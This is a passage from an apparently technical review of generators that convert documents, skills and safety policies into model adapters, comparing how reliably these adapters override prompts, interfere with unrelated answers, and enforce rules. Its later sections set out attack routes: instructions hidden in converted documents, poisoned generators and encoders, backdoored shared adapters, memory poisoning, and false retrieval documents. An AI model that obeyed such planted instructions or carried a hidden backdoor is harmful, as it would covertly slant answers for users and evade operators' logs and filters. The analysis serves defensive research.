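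There is some evidence about procedures, which are closer to rules than facts are. *LatentSkill* (2026) uses SHINE's architecture to convert agents' skill files into adapters, and tests them in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. A prompt attack meant to hijack the agent lowered its success rate from 52.9% to 8.6% when the skill was in the prompt, and from 74.3% to 38.6% when it was in an adapter. The adapter version did better under attack but still lost about half its successes. The comparison does not include an attacked agent without the skill, so it's unclear how much of the resistance came from the adapter.

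Zheng and colleagues also found a way to change whether the model follows the adapter or the prompt. They recorded how an adapter shifts the model's internal activations just before it answers, averaged that shift over 1,000 questions and added the average to the model's activations on 100 new questions. This moved probability from the prompt's answer to the adapter's, and adding the equivalent shift for prompts did the reverse. An operator could perhaps use this to give an adapter priority, but it might make the model ignore legitimate information in the prompt.

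### Combining an adapter with other knowledge

Applying a rule often takes more than recalling it. A policy may tell a model to refuse questions about controlled drugs without listing them, so the model has to combine the rule with its own knowledge of which drugs are controlled. Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of combination with 2,400 two-step questions. A simple question of this type might ask for the currency of a company's home country when the adapter holds the fact that the company is Finnish. The model has to connect the company to Finland, and Finland to the euro.

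The model can answer some of those questions without connecting the two facts. For example, if the adapter and prompt mention only one currency, the model can just name it. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a second version with two parallel chains, such as two companies from two countries. The question names one company, so a model that ignores the name will often give the answer for the other. The scores below for the second version are averages over questions about each chain.

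| First fact | Second fact | Correct with one chain | Correct with two chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Prompt | Base model | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.7% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.7% |

The base model could combine its own knowledge with the prompt in either order, but almost never with an adapter. When the adapter held the first fact, the model usually stopped at the intermediate answer, "Finland". With two chains, it named each company's country about equally often, whichever company the question asked about. It seems to have matched the type of fact in the question, but not the company.

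The fifth row shows that a simple test can overstate a model's reasoning ability. The score fell from 96.4% to 1.7% when the shortcut no longer worked. Results on three-step questions were misleading in the same way. The model gave the right final answer to between 22% and 68% of them, depending on the order of the sources, but when there were two chains, it chose the two final answers at similar rates.

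A policy with parallel clauses could fail in the same way. If one adapter stores that warehouse staff may see stock levels and sales staff may see prices, the model might apply either permission to either group. If the adapter stores the rule "refuse questions about controlled drugs" but the base model stores which drugs are controlled, the model might refuse only questions that use the word "controlled".

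KID-Bench gives a more favorable result. On its 50 combination questions, Gemma-2B with a Doc-to-LoRA adapter scored 68%, compared with 74% with the document in the prompt. But one sample item pairs a document about a Finnish company with the question "What currency does Finland use?", which a model can answer without any document. If many items are like this, the score mostly measures whether the adapter left the base model's knowledge intact.

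### Damage to unrelated questions

An adapter can also damage answers unrelated to its description, which is called interference. Charakorn and colleagues tested Doc-to-LoRA for interference by replacing every passage in SQuAD with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." The model then had to answer from what it already knew, so scores were low in every condition.

| Method | Assistant sentence | Unrelated book chapter |
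|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| Ordinary context distillation | 0.211 | 0.203 |

When the generator converted one harmless sentence into an adapter, the score fell by more than half. Ordinary context distillation into an adapter of the same rank did no damage, so the drop came from what the generator had learned rather than from storing text as weights.

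Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to treat every later question as being about the text, because every question in its training data was. If so, the adapted model may be drawing on a text that doesn't contain the answer when its own knowledge would work better. The problem may be worse for SQuAD questions because some of them were in the training data, always paired with a passage that contained the answer. Charakorn and colleagues suggest adding irrelevant questions to the training data, so that the generator also learns when not to change the model's answers. They also mention continual learning methods that restrict which weights an update can change.

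The result suggests that converting a system prompt into parameters may work poorly. System prompts typically open with a line like "You are a useful assistant", and users ask assistants about all kinds of subjects.

Cheng and colleagues found less damage on other tests. Gemma averaged 90.8% on 26 general-knowledge questions with adapters for unrelated documents attached, and 88.5% without an adapter. The result was different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy on 200 of these questions, averaged over adapters for three unrelated documents.

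| Setting | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 31.5% | 65.5% |
| Adapter as generated | 28.0% | 66.7% |
| Selective Layer Boosting | 23.3% | 67.5% |
| Conflict-Aware Internalization | 20.2% | 68.0% |

Accuracy fell on Gemma as the adapter got stronger, but rose slightly on Mistral. Cheng and colleagues think the adapter pushes Gemma toward the answer that seems more likely, which is the wrong one on questions like these. Cohen and Shapira used a different generator and base model, and their generated updates also lowered scores on TruthfulQA. The drop didn't occur on Mistral, so an operator needs to test each base model.

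Their remedy is to switch the adapter off when it isn't relevant. The system uses the plain base model unless the question and the document share at least one content word of four or more letters. This brought Gemma's TruthfulQA score back to 31.2% and left the results on deep conflicts at 71%.

This kind of check works much better for facts than for rules. The rule "Never state a dose for a child" shares no content word with "How much ibuprofen can my toddler have?", so the system would switch the rule off for the question it was written to cover. Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with abbreviations such as WHO and partly fixed it with a list of expansions. A rule such as "answer only in French" applies to every question, so no relevance test can help.

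### Several descriptions at once

Operators will often want more than one description to apply at once. They could generate an adapter for each description and add the adapters together, as Doc-to-LoRA does with the chunks of a long text, but *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) found a reason why this works badly.

One study generated adapters for 500 SQuAD passages and measured how closely their weight changes pointed in the same direction. Adapters that an optimizer had trained separately on each passage had an average cosine similarity between 0.001 and 0.025, so they were almost perpendicular to one another. The average was 0.144 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.888 for SHINE. Most of a SHINE adapter is therefore the same whatever passage it came from.

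This matters for addition because shared parts accumulate. If N adapters have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of c, the length of their sum is

√( N + N(N − 1)c )

This is √10, or about 3.2, for ten perpendicular adapters and about 9.5 for ten SHINE adapters. Each passage's own contribution is no larger than before, but the part the adapters share is nearly ten times as strong as in a single adapter.

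Yang and colleagues combined adapters for two, five and ten passages and asked questions about each passage. They also tried averaging the adapters and compressing the result back to rank 8. Their own method, Latent Merger, combines the latents, which are the intermediate numbers a generator computes just before it produces A and B. A small trained network adds a correction to the average of the latents for all the passages, and the generator's unchanged output layers turn the result into a single adapter. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

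| Method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2 | 5 | 10 | SHINE: 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the adapters | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaging and compressing the adapters | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Averaging the latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

A separate adapter for each passage scored 66.8 with Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 with SHINE. Adding five SHINE adapters together reduced the score to zero, as expected from the formula. For two Doc-to-LoRA passages, an uncompressed average scored 24.1, half the score of the compressed average. This is puzzling because compression can only discard information.

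Latent Merger was the best method on SQuAD throughout, but with ten passages it kept only about a third of Doc-to-LoRA's separate-adapter score and about half of SHINE's. With fifty passages, on a slightly different set of questions, the Doc-to-LoRA version scored 13.0, compared with 10.6 for a model with no adapter, so the merged adapter retained almost nothing from the passages. A single rank-8 adapter probably can't hold that much information.

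Differences between the tests may explain why Doc-to-LoRA's near-perfect retrieval from 40 chunks, described earlier, seems inconsistent with these results. Only one chunk in the Doc-to-LoRA test contained anything worth remembering, whereas every passage in Yang and colleagues' test held facts that the model needed. Charakorn and colleagues had also trained a generator specifically for their test.

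Yang and colleagues did not test documents that contradict one another, which policies from different departments often do. Cheng and colleagues came a little closer by putting three false statements into one document. The boosted adapter overrode 8 of the 18 facts (44%), compared with about 70% when each statement had its own document. Yang and colleagues also point out that merging may make it harder to remove one document's contribution later. An operator who withdraws a policy would therefore probably have to merge the remaining ones again.

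*LatentSkill* suggests that splitting descriptions into parts before combining them helps. Its skill files share some sections, such as general advice and common mistakes, so adding two whole adapters counts those sections twice. The paper combined a skill for examining objects under a lamp with one for picking objects up, and tested the result on 31 examination tasks. The examination skill alone succeeded on 21 of them. Adding the two adapters gave 20, and generating one adapter from the joined texts gave 19. Generating an adapter for each section and adding the shared sections only once gave 25. That is only four more tasks than the examination skill alone, but the method makes sense given how closely generated adapters resemble one another.

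The paper also reports a test with paraphrased skill files. In ALFWorld, success fell from 74.3% to 67.9% with the adapter and from 52.9% to 50.7% with the same text in the prompt. The adapter still did better overall but was more sensitive to the new wording. This was a single test on one kind of description, and the difference amounts to a handful of games.

### How strong to make an adapter

Strengthening an adapter increases all of its effects, including the unwanted ones. *LatentSkill* shows this most clearly, by varying the multiplier on its adapters from 0 to 1.2, where 1 is the strength the generator produced. On household tasks in familiar rooms, success rose from 43.6% with no adapter to 74.3% at a strength of 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2, well below the rate with no adapter. In unfamiliar rooms, it peaked at 70.9% at 0.5 and fell to 8.2% at 1.2.

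Doc-to-LoRA's adapters tolerate a larger multiplier. Cheng and colleagues varied it on Gemma-2B and measured success on deep conflicts, recall of invented facts, and F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions whose passages were in the adapter.

| Multiplier | Deep conflicts | Invented facts | SQuAD, quarter of layers boosted | SQuAD, all layers boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
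| 1.75 | 60.9 | 97.5 | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| 2.5 | 69.6 | 96.7 | 63.9 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 96.7 | 64.2 | 47.5 |

Boosting with a multiplier of up to 1.75 causes almost no loss of performance on these tests. Beyond that, the model gets worse at answering questions about the adapter's own text, even though the text doesn't conflict with anything. Boosting fewer layers limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. Recall of invented facts hardly changes, so a developer who measured only that would conclude that a multiplier of 3 was safe.

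The two margins explain why there may be no good multiplier. Suppose the base model favors an old answer by 4 and the adapter shifts the scores by 2.5 toward the new one. The adapter then needs a multiplier above 4/2.5 = 1.6. On an unrelated question, suppose the base model favors the right answer by 1.5 and the same adapter shifts the scores by 0.8 toward a wrong one. Any multiplier above 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, makes that answer wrong. A multiplier of 1.7 gets both questions right. But if the base model had favored the old answer by 6, the multiplier would have to be above 2.4, and every choice would get at least one question wrong. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because later layers don't respond in proportion to changes in earlier ones.

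Choosing a multiplier is harder for a policy because its clauses differ in how much the model has to change. "Be polite" needs almost no strength, while "never apologize" contradicts how most chat models behave. One multiplier for the whole policy will be too weak for some clauses or needlessly strong for others. *LatentSkill* found a similar problem with tasks. On heating tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the setting that worked best overall in familiar rooms scored 21.7 points below the best setting for those tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that many contradictions needed no boost, while some needed a multiplier of 2.5 or more.

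A better generator would set the adapter's strength itself. Cheng and colleagues propose training a generator on documents that contradict the base model, which would reward it for writing a stronger adapter where the base model's prior is strong. Adding the irrelevant questions that Charakorn and colleagues suggest would also penalize it for adapters that change answers the text does not cover. Neither group has reported training a generator this way.

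## Writing conduct and safety policies into weights

Charakorn and colleagues suggested that context distillation in general could convert safety prompts into weights, but they did not test this. It is harder to test whether an adapter has stored a rule of conduct than whether it has stored a fact. If an adapted model can give a four-digit number that appeared only in a hidden document, the adapter must have supplied it. But most chat models already refuse to explain how to build a bomb, so an adapted model will probably refuse whether or not the adapter has stored the rule.

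### Nine policies with switches

The main test so far is Compliance2LoRA, which Pathmanathan and Huang published in July 2026. It uses nine short policy texts. Eight each cover one kind of harm: harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. The ninth allows the model to answer if the request is safe under all the others. The harm policies also permit some content. For example, the crime policy forbids instructions for hacking into a system but allows a historical account of how famous hackers operated.

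A frozen encoder turns each text into an embedding. Trainable attention layers combine the embeddings into one, and a multilayer perceptron turns that into A and B matrices. An operator can switch a policy off by masking its embedding so that the attention layers ignore it. The generator produces one A and B pair for each of seven types of weight matrix, and every layer of the base model uses the same pairs. Text-to-LoRA produces separate pairs for each layer. Pathmanathan and Huang consider the simpler design sufficient because it produced the effect they wanted.

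The training data comes from the base model's own responses, as in context distillation. For each harmful request in the Star 41K dataset, the model wrote four responses: one with all the policies in its prompt, one with all except the relevant policy, one with only the relevant policy, and one with none. The base models are reasoning models, so their responses include written reasoning about the policies.

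Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the generator learns to produce adapters that make each response more probable when the matching policies are switched on. The prompt contains no policy text during this stage. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. When the relevant policy is on, the preferred response is the one the model generated with that policy in its prompt. When the policy is off, the preference is reversed, so the generator is also trained to make the model stop following a policy.

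Pathmanathan and Huang tested models of two sizes on held-out requests from the same dataset. A separate model, Llama Guard, judged what share of the responses was safe.

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Dedicated training | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Generated adapter | 0.901 | 0.976 |

On the larger model, the share of unsafe responses fell from 20% to 2.4%. The comparison with prompting needs some caution, because another of the paper's tables lists the same scores, 0.875 and 0.936, for generated adapters with the relevant policy switched off. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

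The generated adapter also shortened the average query by 72% compared with putting the policies in the prompt. Dedicated training shortened it by 70%, so the generator's main advantage over dedicated training is that one model can serve every combination of policies.

### How much the policy text contributes

The model with dedicated training is this study's closest equivalent to an adapter that uses no description. It learned from responses written with the policies in the prompt, but it receives no policy text or embedding when it answers. With 7 billion weights, its safety gain was 0.170, or 97% of the generator's gain of 0.176. With 1.5 billion weights, its gain was 71% of the generator's. So, at least for the larger model, the generator's high score with all policies on is very weak evidence that it uses the policy embeddings.

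Switching policies off is a better test. If the privacy embedding controls how the model handles private information, masking it should make the model less safe on privacy requests and change little else. After the first training stage, the 7-billion-weight model was still safe on 90.9% of the Star 41K requests with the relevant policy off, compared with 80.0% for the base model. Much of the added safety therefore remained without the policy that was supposed to provide it. The second stage should make the switches more effective, and safety did fall further in some categories, but it hardly changed in others, such as violence. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the lack of change to the base model's training, which had already taught it to refuse those requests.

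Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the test can show little about the effect of the policy text. If a model already responds safely to 98% of violent requests, a perfect adapter would score only two points higher than one that does nothing. A rule against something harmless, such as discussing chess, would be a much clearer test because the base model would not otherwise refuse.

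Two of the paper's sample responses show how hard the switches are to interpret. When someone asked the model to arrange a meeting for sex, it refused and cited the policy on sexual content. With that policy and the privacy policy off, it still refused, but cited harassment and violence instead. In the other example, someone asked for intimate details of a musician's addiction and treatment. The model refused with every policy on and answered with the misinformation and privacy policies off. But its reasoning for the refusal had cited self-harm and sexual content, policies that were still on, so anyone relying on that reasoning would have expected it to refuse again.

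Pathmanathan and Huang also had a language model count how many responses reasoned explicitly about each of three policies. These are the counts for the larger model with a generated adapter:

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
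| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

Switching off a policy always reduced reasoning about it, even though the generator had never trained with two policies off together. This is good evidence that the switches work, but about two thirds of the reasoning about sexual content remained after that policy was switched off. Deleting the policy from an ordinary prompt had a similar effect, which suggests that most of this reasoning comes from the base model and not from the policy, whether it is in the prompt or the weights. Switching off the privacy and sexual content policies also increased reasoning about misinformation by 35%, although the misinformation policy was still on.

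### Rewordings, new policies and harmless requests

Every experiment used the same nine policy texts, so their embeddings are constants and the adapter depends only on which of the nine policies are switched on. Nine arbitrary codes might work just as well, as arbitrary country codes did when Abdalla and colleagues used them instead of descriptions of cultures. Retraining the generator with random vectors in place of the policy embeddings would show whether they do.

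The eight harm policies can be on or off in 256 combinations. Training covers 18 of them: all on, all off, eight with only one policy on, and eight with only one policy off. The tests with two policies off show that the generator can handle some new combinations. But Pathmanathan and Huang did not test a reworded policy or a new one, so there is no evidence that an operator could edit the privacy policy, or add one on gambling, and get a model that follows it.

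They did not test for over-refusal either, which is when a model refuses requests it should answer. A model that refused everything would normally get a perfect safety rate, but it would violate the policies, which explicitly allow some answers, such as an explanation of historical battles. The abstract states that the method does not sacrifice task performance, but the paper reports no general task benchmark.

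The evidence on adversarial prompts is unclear. The second test set, DAN, comes from a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang chose it because its requests have harm labels, but they do not state whether they kept the surrounding jailbreak text. A user might not need a jailbreak if prompts override policies in adapters as often as they override facts.

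Better data for testing policy text already exists. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions broke a written policy. Some of its examples keep the actions the same but change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. Others reorder the rules or add relevant rules that the agent did not break, without changing the meaning of the correct verdict. The policies range from one rule to a hundred, and there are 10,939 training examples. *AdaGuard* takes the policy as text and does not generate weights. Training a policy generator on this data would require adding correct responses, because the examples contain verdicts on an agent's actions instead.

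### Generating styles and personas from text

Research on activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs rather than its weights, provides stronger evidence that generators can follow unfamiliar descriptions. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork to turn an instruction, such as one to use C/C++ syntax, into a vector that is added to the activations at one layer. The hypernetwork also uses the base model's activations on the user's question, so the same instruction gives different vectors for different questions.

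The roughly 16,000 training instructions are based on labels for features that sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, found inside a model. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), addressed the question (I) and was fluent (F). The final score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

It is zero if any of the three is zero, so a response that expresses the concept but ignores the question gets nothing.

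Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, used the same test for a method called FLAS. It moves the activations in three steps and recalculates the direction at each step:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, t_k, c)

Here h_k is the activations after k steps, c is the description, t_k is the time at that step, N is the number of steps, and T sets the overall strength. The network v is the trained part. The table gives scores for descriptions that neither generator had trained on, with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 as the base model.

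| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer scored slightly higher than prompting on instructions from its training set, but clearly lower on new ones. Policy generators that researchers have tested only on their training policies may likewise do worse on new ones. FLAS scored higher than prompting on both models, though by only 0.022 on the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for FLAS's score on the smaller model is about ±0.046.

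Jin and colleagues also disabled the part of FLAS that brings in the description, and the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.109. This clearly shows that the generator depends on the text, since the concepts are arbitrary and no general improvement would make a model bring up the right one. However, the instructions mostly name something to include. A safety policy usually specifies what to leave out and under what conditions, which is probably harder to learn.

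*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both generators with prompting and 20 other methods. It measured eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge and mathematics, increased bias, weaker resistance to harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects on average. This held for almost all of a million random weightings of the eleven measures. However, the study trained the generators on only 500 descriptions, and Jin and colleagues found that FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 to outperform prompting on new descriptions.

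Both generators also lost more of their effect than prompting did when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its improvement from English, HyperSteer kept 57% and FLAS kept 43%. On the larger model, they kept 95%, 76% and 70%, respectively. HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly as before, but its responses strayed further from the question and became less fluent. An operator who tested a generated policy only in English could miss a similar problem.

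Other generators produce adapters that imitate a person's preferences or style. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes generating a LoRA adapter from a user profile, which normally combines a written summary of the user's history with a few relevant past interactions. On classification tasks with new users, the generated adapters averaged 58.0% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for a shared adapter with no profile and 57.5% for the base model with the user's full history in its prompt.

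The profile therefore added 5.8 points to the shared adapter's score, far more than task descriptions added in Text-to-LoRA. Some of this gain probably comes from the past interactions, which can work like examples of the right answer. For users unlike those in the training set, the results were closer to those from prompting. The generated adapters did worse than putting the full history in the prompt on sorting news articles (62.4% versus 65.5%) but better on tagging movies (54.3% versus 47.9%).

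Tan and colleagues found that the variety of training users mattered much more than their number. Increasing the number of user clusters in the training data from 10 to 50 raised the F1 score for unusual users from about 0.508 to 0.560, while adding more users had almost no effect. If policies work the same way, writing new policies will help much more than collecting more requests for the same nine.

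*PHASE-Tree* (2026), a system for role-playing characters, offers generated adapters as a way to save tokens, but most of its tests put the character's description in the prompt.

### Domain adapters without refusals

An adapter can also change a model's conduct when its description contains nothing about conduct. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for eight professional domains, such as medicine and law. With adapters trained only on ordinary domain data, harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time on average across seven base models. Adding safety examples to the training data lowered the rate to 1.4%.

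These base models had only been pretrained and had not learned to refuse harmful requests, so the adapters failed to add refusals rather than removing existing ones. Most companies start from a chat model that already refuses such requests, and there is evidence that fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning raised a chat model's rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%. In the paper's own tests on fine-tuned versions of two chat models, the rate was between 19% and 31%.

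Both studies used adapters trained by an optimizer rather than produced by a generator. Still, the supervised version of Text-to-LoRA is trained on task examples in which the model is supposed to answer, much like the domain data in those studies. A description of a medical question-answering task could therefore produce an adapter that answers medical questions well but also weakens the model's refusals. The operator couldn't tell this from the description, so they should test refusals again after attaching any generated adapter.

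Adding a second adapter for safety may not be enough. Arazzi and colleagues compared the weights of each domain adapter with those of a version trained on the same data plus safety examples. The differences pointed in almost unrelated directions across domains, so the change that makes a medical adapter safe will not necessarily work for a legal one. A policy adapter generated from text alone has the same weights whichever domain adapter it is combined with.

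The proposed remedy is a network that takes the weights of an unsafe adapter and outputs a corrected version. It reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to 13% and preserved about 88% of the adapters' domain knowledge. Correcting a new adapter requires no training data. But 13% is about nine times the rate for adapters trained with safety examples from the start.

### Generating a safety check for each model

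HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and generates a small network to run beside it. Aliev and colleagues first run a few prompts from the fine-tuned model's domain through that model and average the activations at each layer to get a fingerprint of its internal state. A hypernetwork turns the fingerprint into the weights of the side network, which is about 3% to 4% as large as the model.

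The side network uses the model's activations to score each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 22 datasets and trained a side network for each one. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce the side networks' weights and to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. In each test, it trained on 18 datasets and then generated side networks for models fine-tuned on the other four. The rate of harmful responses fell below 1% for all of these models, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of its previous level on average. The side networks therefore seem to refuse few ordinary task questions, but task accuracy is weak evidence of whether they refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

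This is a much larger and more clearly measured improvement than the policy switches produced in Compliance2LoRA, but HyperSafe's hypernetwork takes only the fingerprint of the fine-tuned model as input, not a written policy. Its definition of harm comes from the labels in its training data, so an operator who wanted a different rule would have to relabel the data and train again. The side network can only allow or refuse a whole prompt, so it also could not enforce a rule such as "answer questions about medicines but never state a dose".

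A generator could take both a policy and a fingerprint of the model as input. It could then adjust the policy to different models, including those with task adapters attached. Its training data would need many different policies and models, with correct responses for each combination.

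## How untrusted text and poisoned generators can plant behavior

Generated adapters can drop exceptions and damage unrelated answers even when everyone involved is honest. An attacker could try to cause these failures deliberately, or to add behavior the operator never asked for. Such an attack is plausible, but as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one against a system that turns text into weights. The best available evidence comes from research on poisoned documents, backdoored adapters and models that learn from their users.

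### Where an attacker could get in

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | How long the effect lasts | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description or document | Part of the text that an operator converts | Until someone deletes the adapter or regenerates it from clean text | Everyone who uses that adapter |
| Generator's training data | Some training texts or responses, or the training run itself | Until someone retrains the generator and replaces the adapters it wrote | Everyone who uses the generator, even with an honest description |
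| Text encoder | The encoder file that the generator relies on | Until someone restores the encoder and regenerates the adapters | Everyone whose descriptions pass through it |
| Stored adapter | The file, cache or registry that holds it | Until someone replaces it | Everyone who loads it |
| Another agent | The agent that supplies the weights, or the text it processes | One answer, or longer if the receiver keeps the weights | The receiving agent and its users |

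The document is the easiest target because the attacker needs no access to the operator's computers. An attacker can use a web page, a downloaded skill file or a user's message if the operator's system later converts it into parameters. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a generator that turns full documents into LoRA weights, so anyone who can add a document to its collection may be able to plant behavior. In vSFT, the agent's weights change in response to a supervisor's written feedback, so the risk comes from anyone who can write or alter that feedback.

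Poisoning the generator takes more access than planting text in a description, but it does more damage because reviewing the description no longer helps. A poisoned generator might write a harmful adapter only when the description contains a certain phrase. It might also put the same hidden behavior into every adapter, to be triggered later by something a user types. Generated adapters, especially SHINE's, already have a lot in common, and what they share is an obvious place to hide such behavior.

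A tampered text encoder could give one description the embedding that belongs to another. The generator would then write an ordinary adapter for the wrong task. An attacker using this method can only produce adapters the generator can already write. Doc-to-LoRA has no separate encoder to tamper with because it uses the base model itself to encode text. Operators can check a published file against its hash, a short code that changes if the file does, but this can't reveal whether the original was poisoned.

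A stored adapter poses the same risk whether a generator or an optimizer produced it. *LoRATK* (2025) warns that attackers can hide a backdoor in a shared adapter that also improves the model at a useful task, which gives people a reason to download it. According to the paper, people who run models on their own machines are especially exposed because no outside safety system can intervene.

### How this differs from prompt injection

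In an ordinary prompt injection, the hostile text is in the prompt when the model acts on it, so a filter can scan it and a log of the conversation will contain it. Once a generator has converted the text into an adapter, the text is no longer in the prompt, so filters and logs that cover only prompts will miss it. If the adapter is cached, it can carry the text's effects into later sessions with other users.

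Suppose a travel company converts hotel brochures into adapters every night, and one brochure contains an instruction to discourage bookings at other hotels. If the generator encodes that instruction in the adapter's weights, a customer who asks about the city a week later may get a slanted answer. The log will show a normal question and an odd reply, so an investigator would need to know which adapter was attached and which text produced it to trace the cause.

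Converting text to parameters also removes information about who wrote it. Chat models give an operator's instructions extra authority based on where they appear in the prompt, but the matrices A and B have no label for their source.

The result could resemble virtual prompt injection, one of five kinds of backdoor that *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses to test a defense. A model with this backdoor behaves in certain situations as if an attacker's text had been added to the user's instruction. A generator that imitates context distillation well would produce a similar effect from hostile text, unless it was trained not to.

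Memory systems could make the effect last longer. Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, tested converting user memories from a production system called MidBrain into weights. MidBrain condenses records of past interactions into a smaller set of facts and procedures, which it adds to most later requests. A planted instruction that survived the condensing step would therefore affect most of that user's later requests whether the memory was stored as text or weights, but it would be harder to find in weights.

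On a test of user preferences, the model scored 39.1% with the condensed memory in an adapter, 39.0% with it in the prompt, and 37.6% without it. Because the condensed memory adds little in either case, these scores don't show that a single planted entry would work equally well in both forms.

*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) feeds a stream of user sessions into adapter memory. According to the paper, when other systems merge N adapters, each one's signal shrinks to roughly 1/√N of its original strength. Merging adapters from 100 documents would therefore weaken a planted instruction to about a tenth of its original strength, but it would weaken legitimate content just as much. A system that prevents this loss would probably preserve planted instructions too.

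An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. Derehag summed the adapter for a passage that answered a question with adapters for seven irrelevant passages, none of them malicious. On Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score fell from 0.740 to 0.198, while the same model scored 0.870 with the documents as text in its prompt. If a system sums adapters this way, anyone able to add documents to its shared collection could probably ruin its answers by adding more irrelevant ones.

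Injection through weights could also be weaker than injection through prompts. Zheng and colleagues found that models followed a false statement in the prompt about twice as often as one in an adapter, so an operator's written rule might override a planted one. The defender can also conveniently inspect the text at conversion, once per document instead of once per query.

A short description from a trusted author, reviewed by a second person, leaves much less room for an attack than a long document from a stranger. A paragraph takes a minute to read, while a 32,000-token document has about 24,000 words and takes well over an hour. Few people will read it closely enough to notice one bad sentence. But reviewing the text does not protect against a poisoned generator, and trusted authors sometimes paste in material they did not write.

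### Whether a document generator can carry a request

A generator trained only on documents might fail to carry an injection into the weights, because most documents contain facts and an injection contains a request. The closest evidence on this is Doc-to-LoRA's swapped test, described earlier, in which Charakorn and colleagues put the question in the adapter and only the passage in the prompt. Recall was 0.587, well above the 0.185 that the base model scored with the question but no passage.

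The adapted model received no written question, so if it answered the right one, the weights must have encoded what to look for. Charakorn and colleagues conclude that the generator could be used for information other than facts from documents.

However, the baseline of 0.185 is not a fair control, because that model had no passage to copy from and the adapted model did. The adapted model also wrote far more than the answer. For a three-word answer, its recall of 0.587 and precision of 0.044 suggest a response of about 40 words containing roughly 1.8 of the three. A model that summarized the passage would include some of the right words by chance. The missing control is the base model given the passage but no question. If its recall were 0.5, the adapter would account for very little of the 0.587.

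Even with a proper control, the swapped test would not show that an attack works, because it doesn't measure what a successful injection would have to do. The question was the entire text given to the generator, nobody tried to hide it, and the model had no conflicting instructions. An injection would have to work as one sentence in a long document and change the model's answers to later questions. It might also have to outweigh the operator's own prompt.

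In another experiment in the same study, Charakorn and colleagues trained a version of the generator only on text, though it used a vision-language model to process its input. They then gave it photographs and asked the text-only base model to choose among ten labels. The model chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Generators can evidently carry kinds of content they never trained on. An operator who converts images would also need to inspect them for hidden instructions, because a text-only filter would miss those instructions.

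### Poisoned documents and false claims

Retrieval systems face a similar problem when they fetch documents from a collection that outsiders can add to. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ToxicRAG* that, for 61% to 91% of questions, a single false document changed a model's answer to one the attacker had chosen. This range covers tests on three question sets and four models.

The collections held from just over a hundred to about nine thousand passages, while the full versions hold millions. Competition from more documents could lower the success rate. Lu and colleagues left tests of defenses to later work. They distinguish their attack from prompt injection because the documents state false facts and give no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them.

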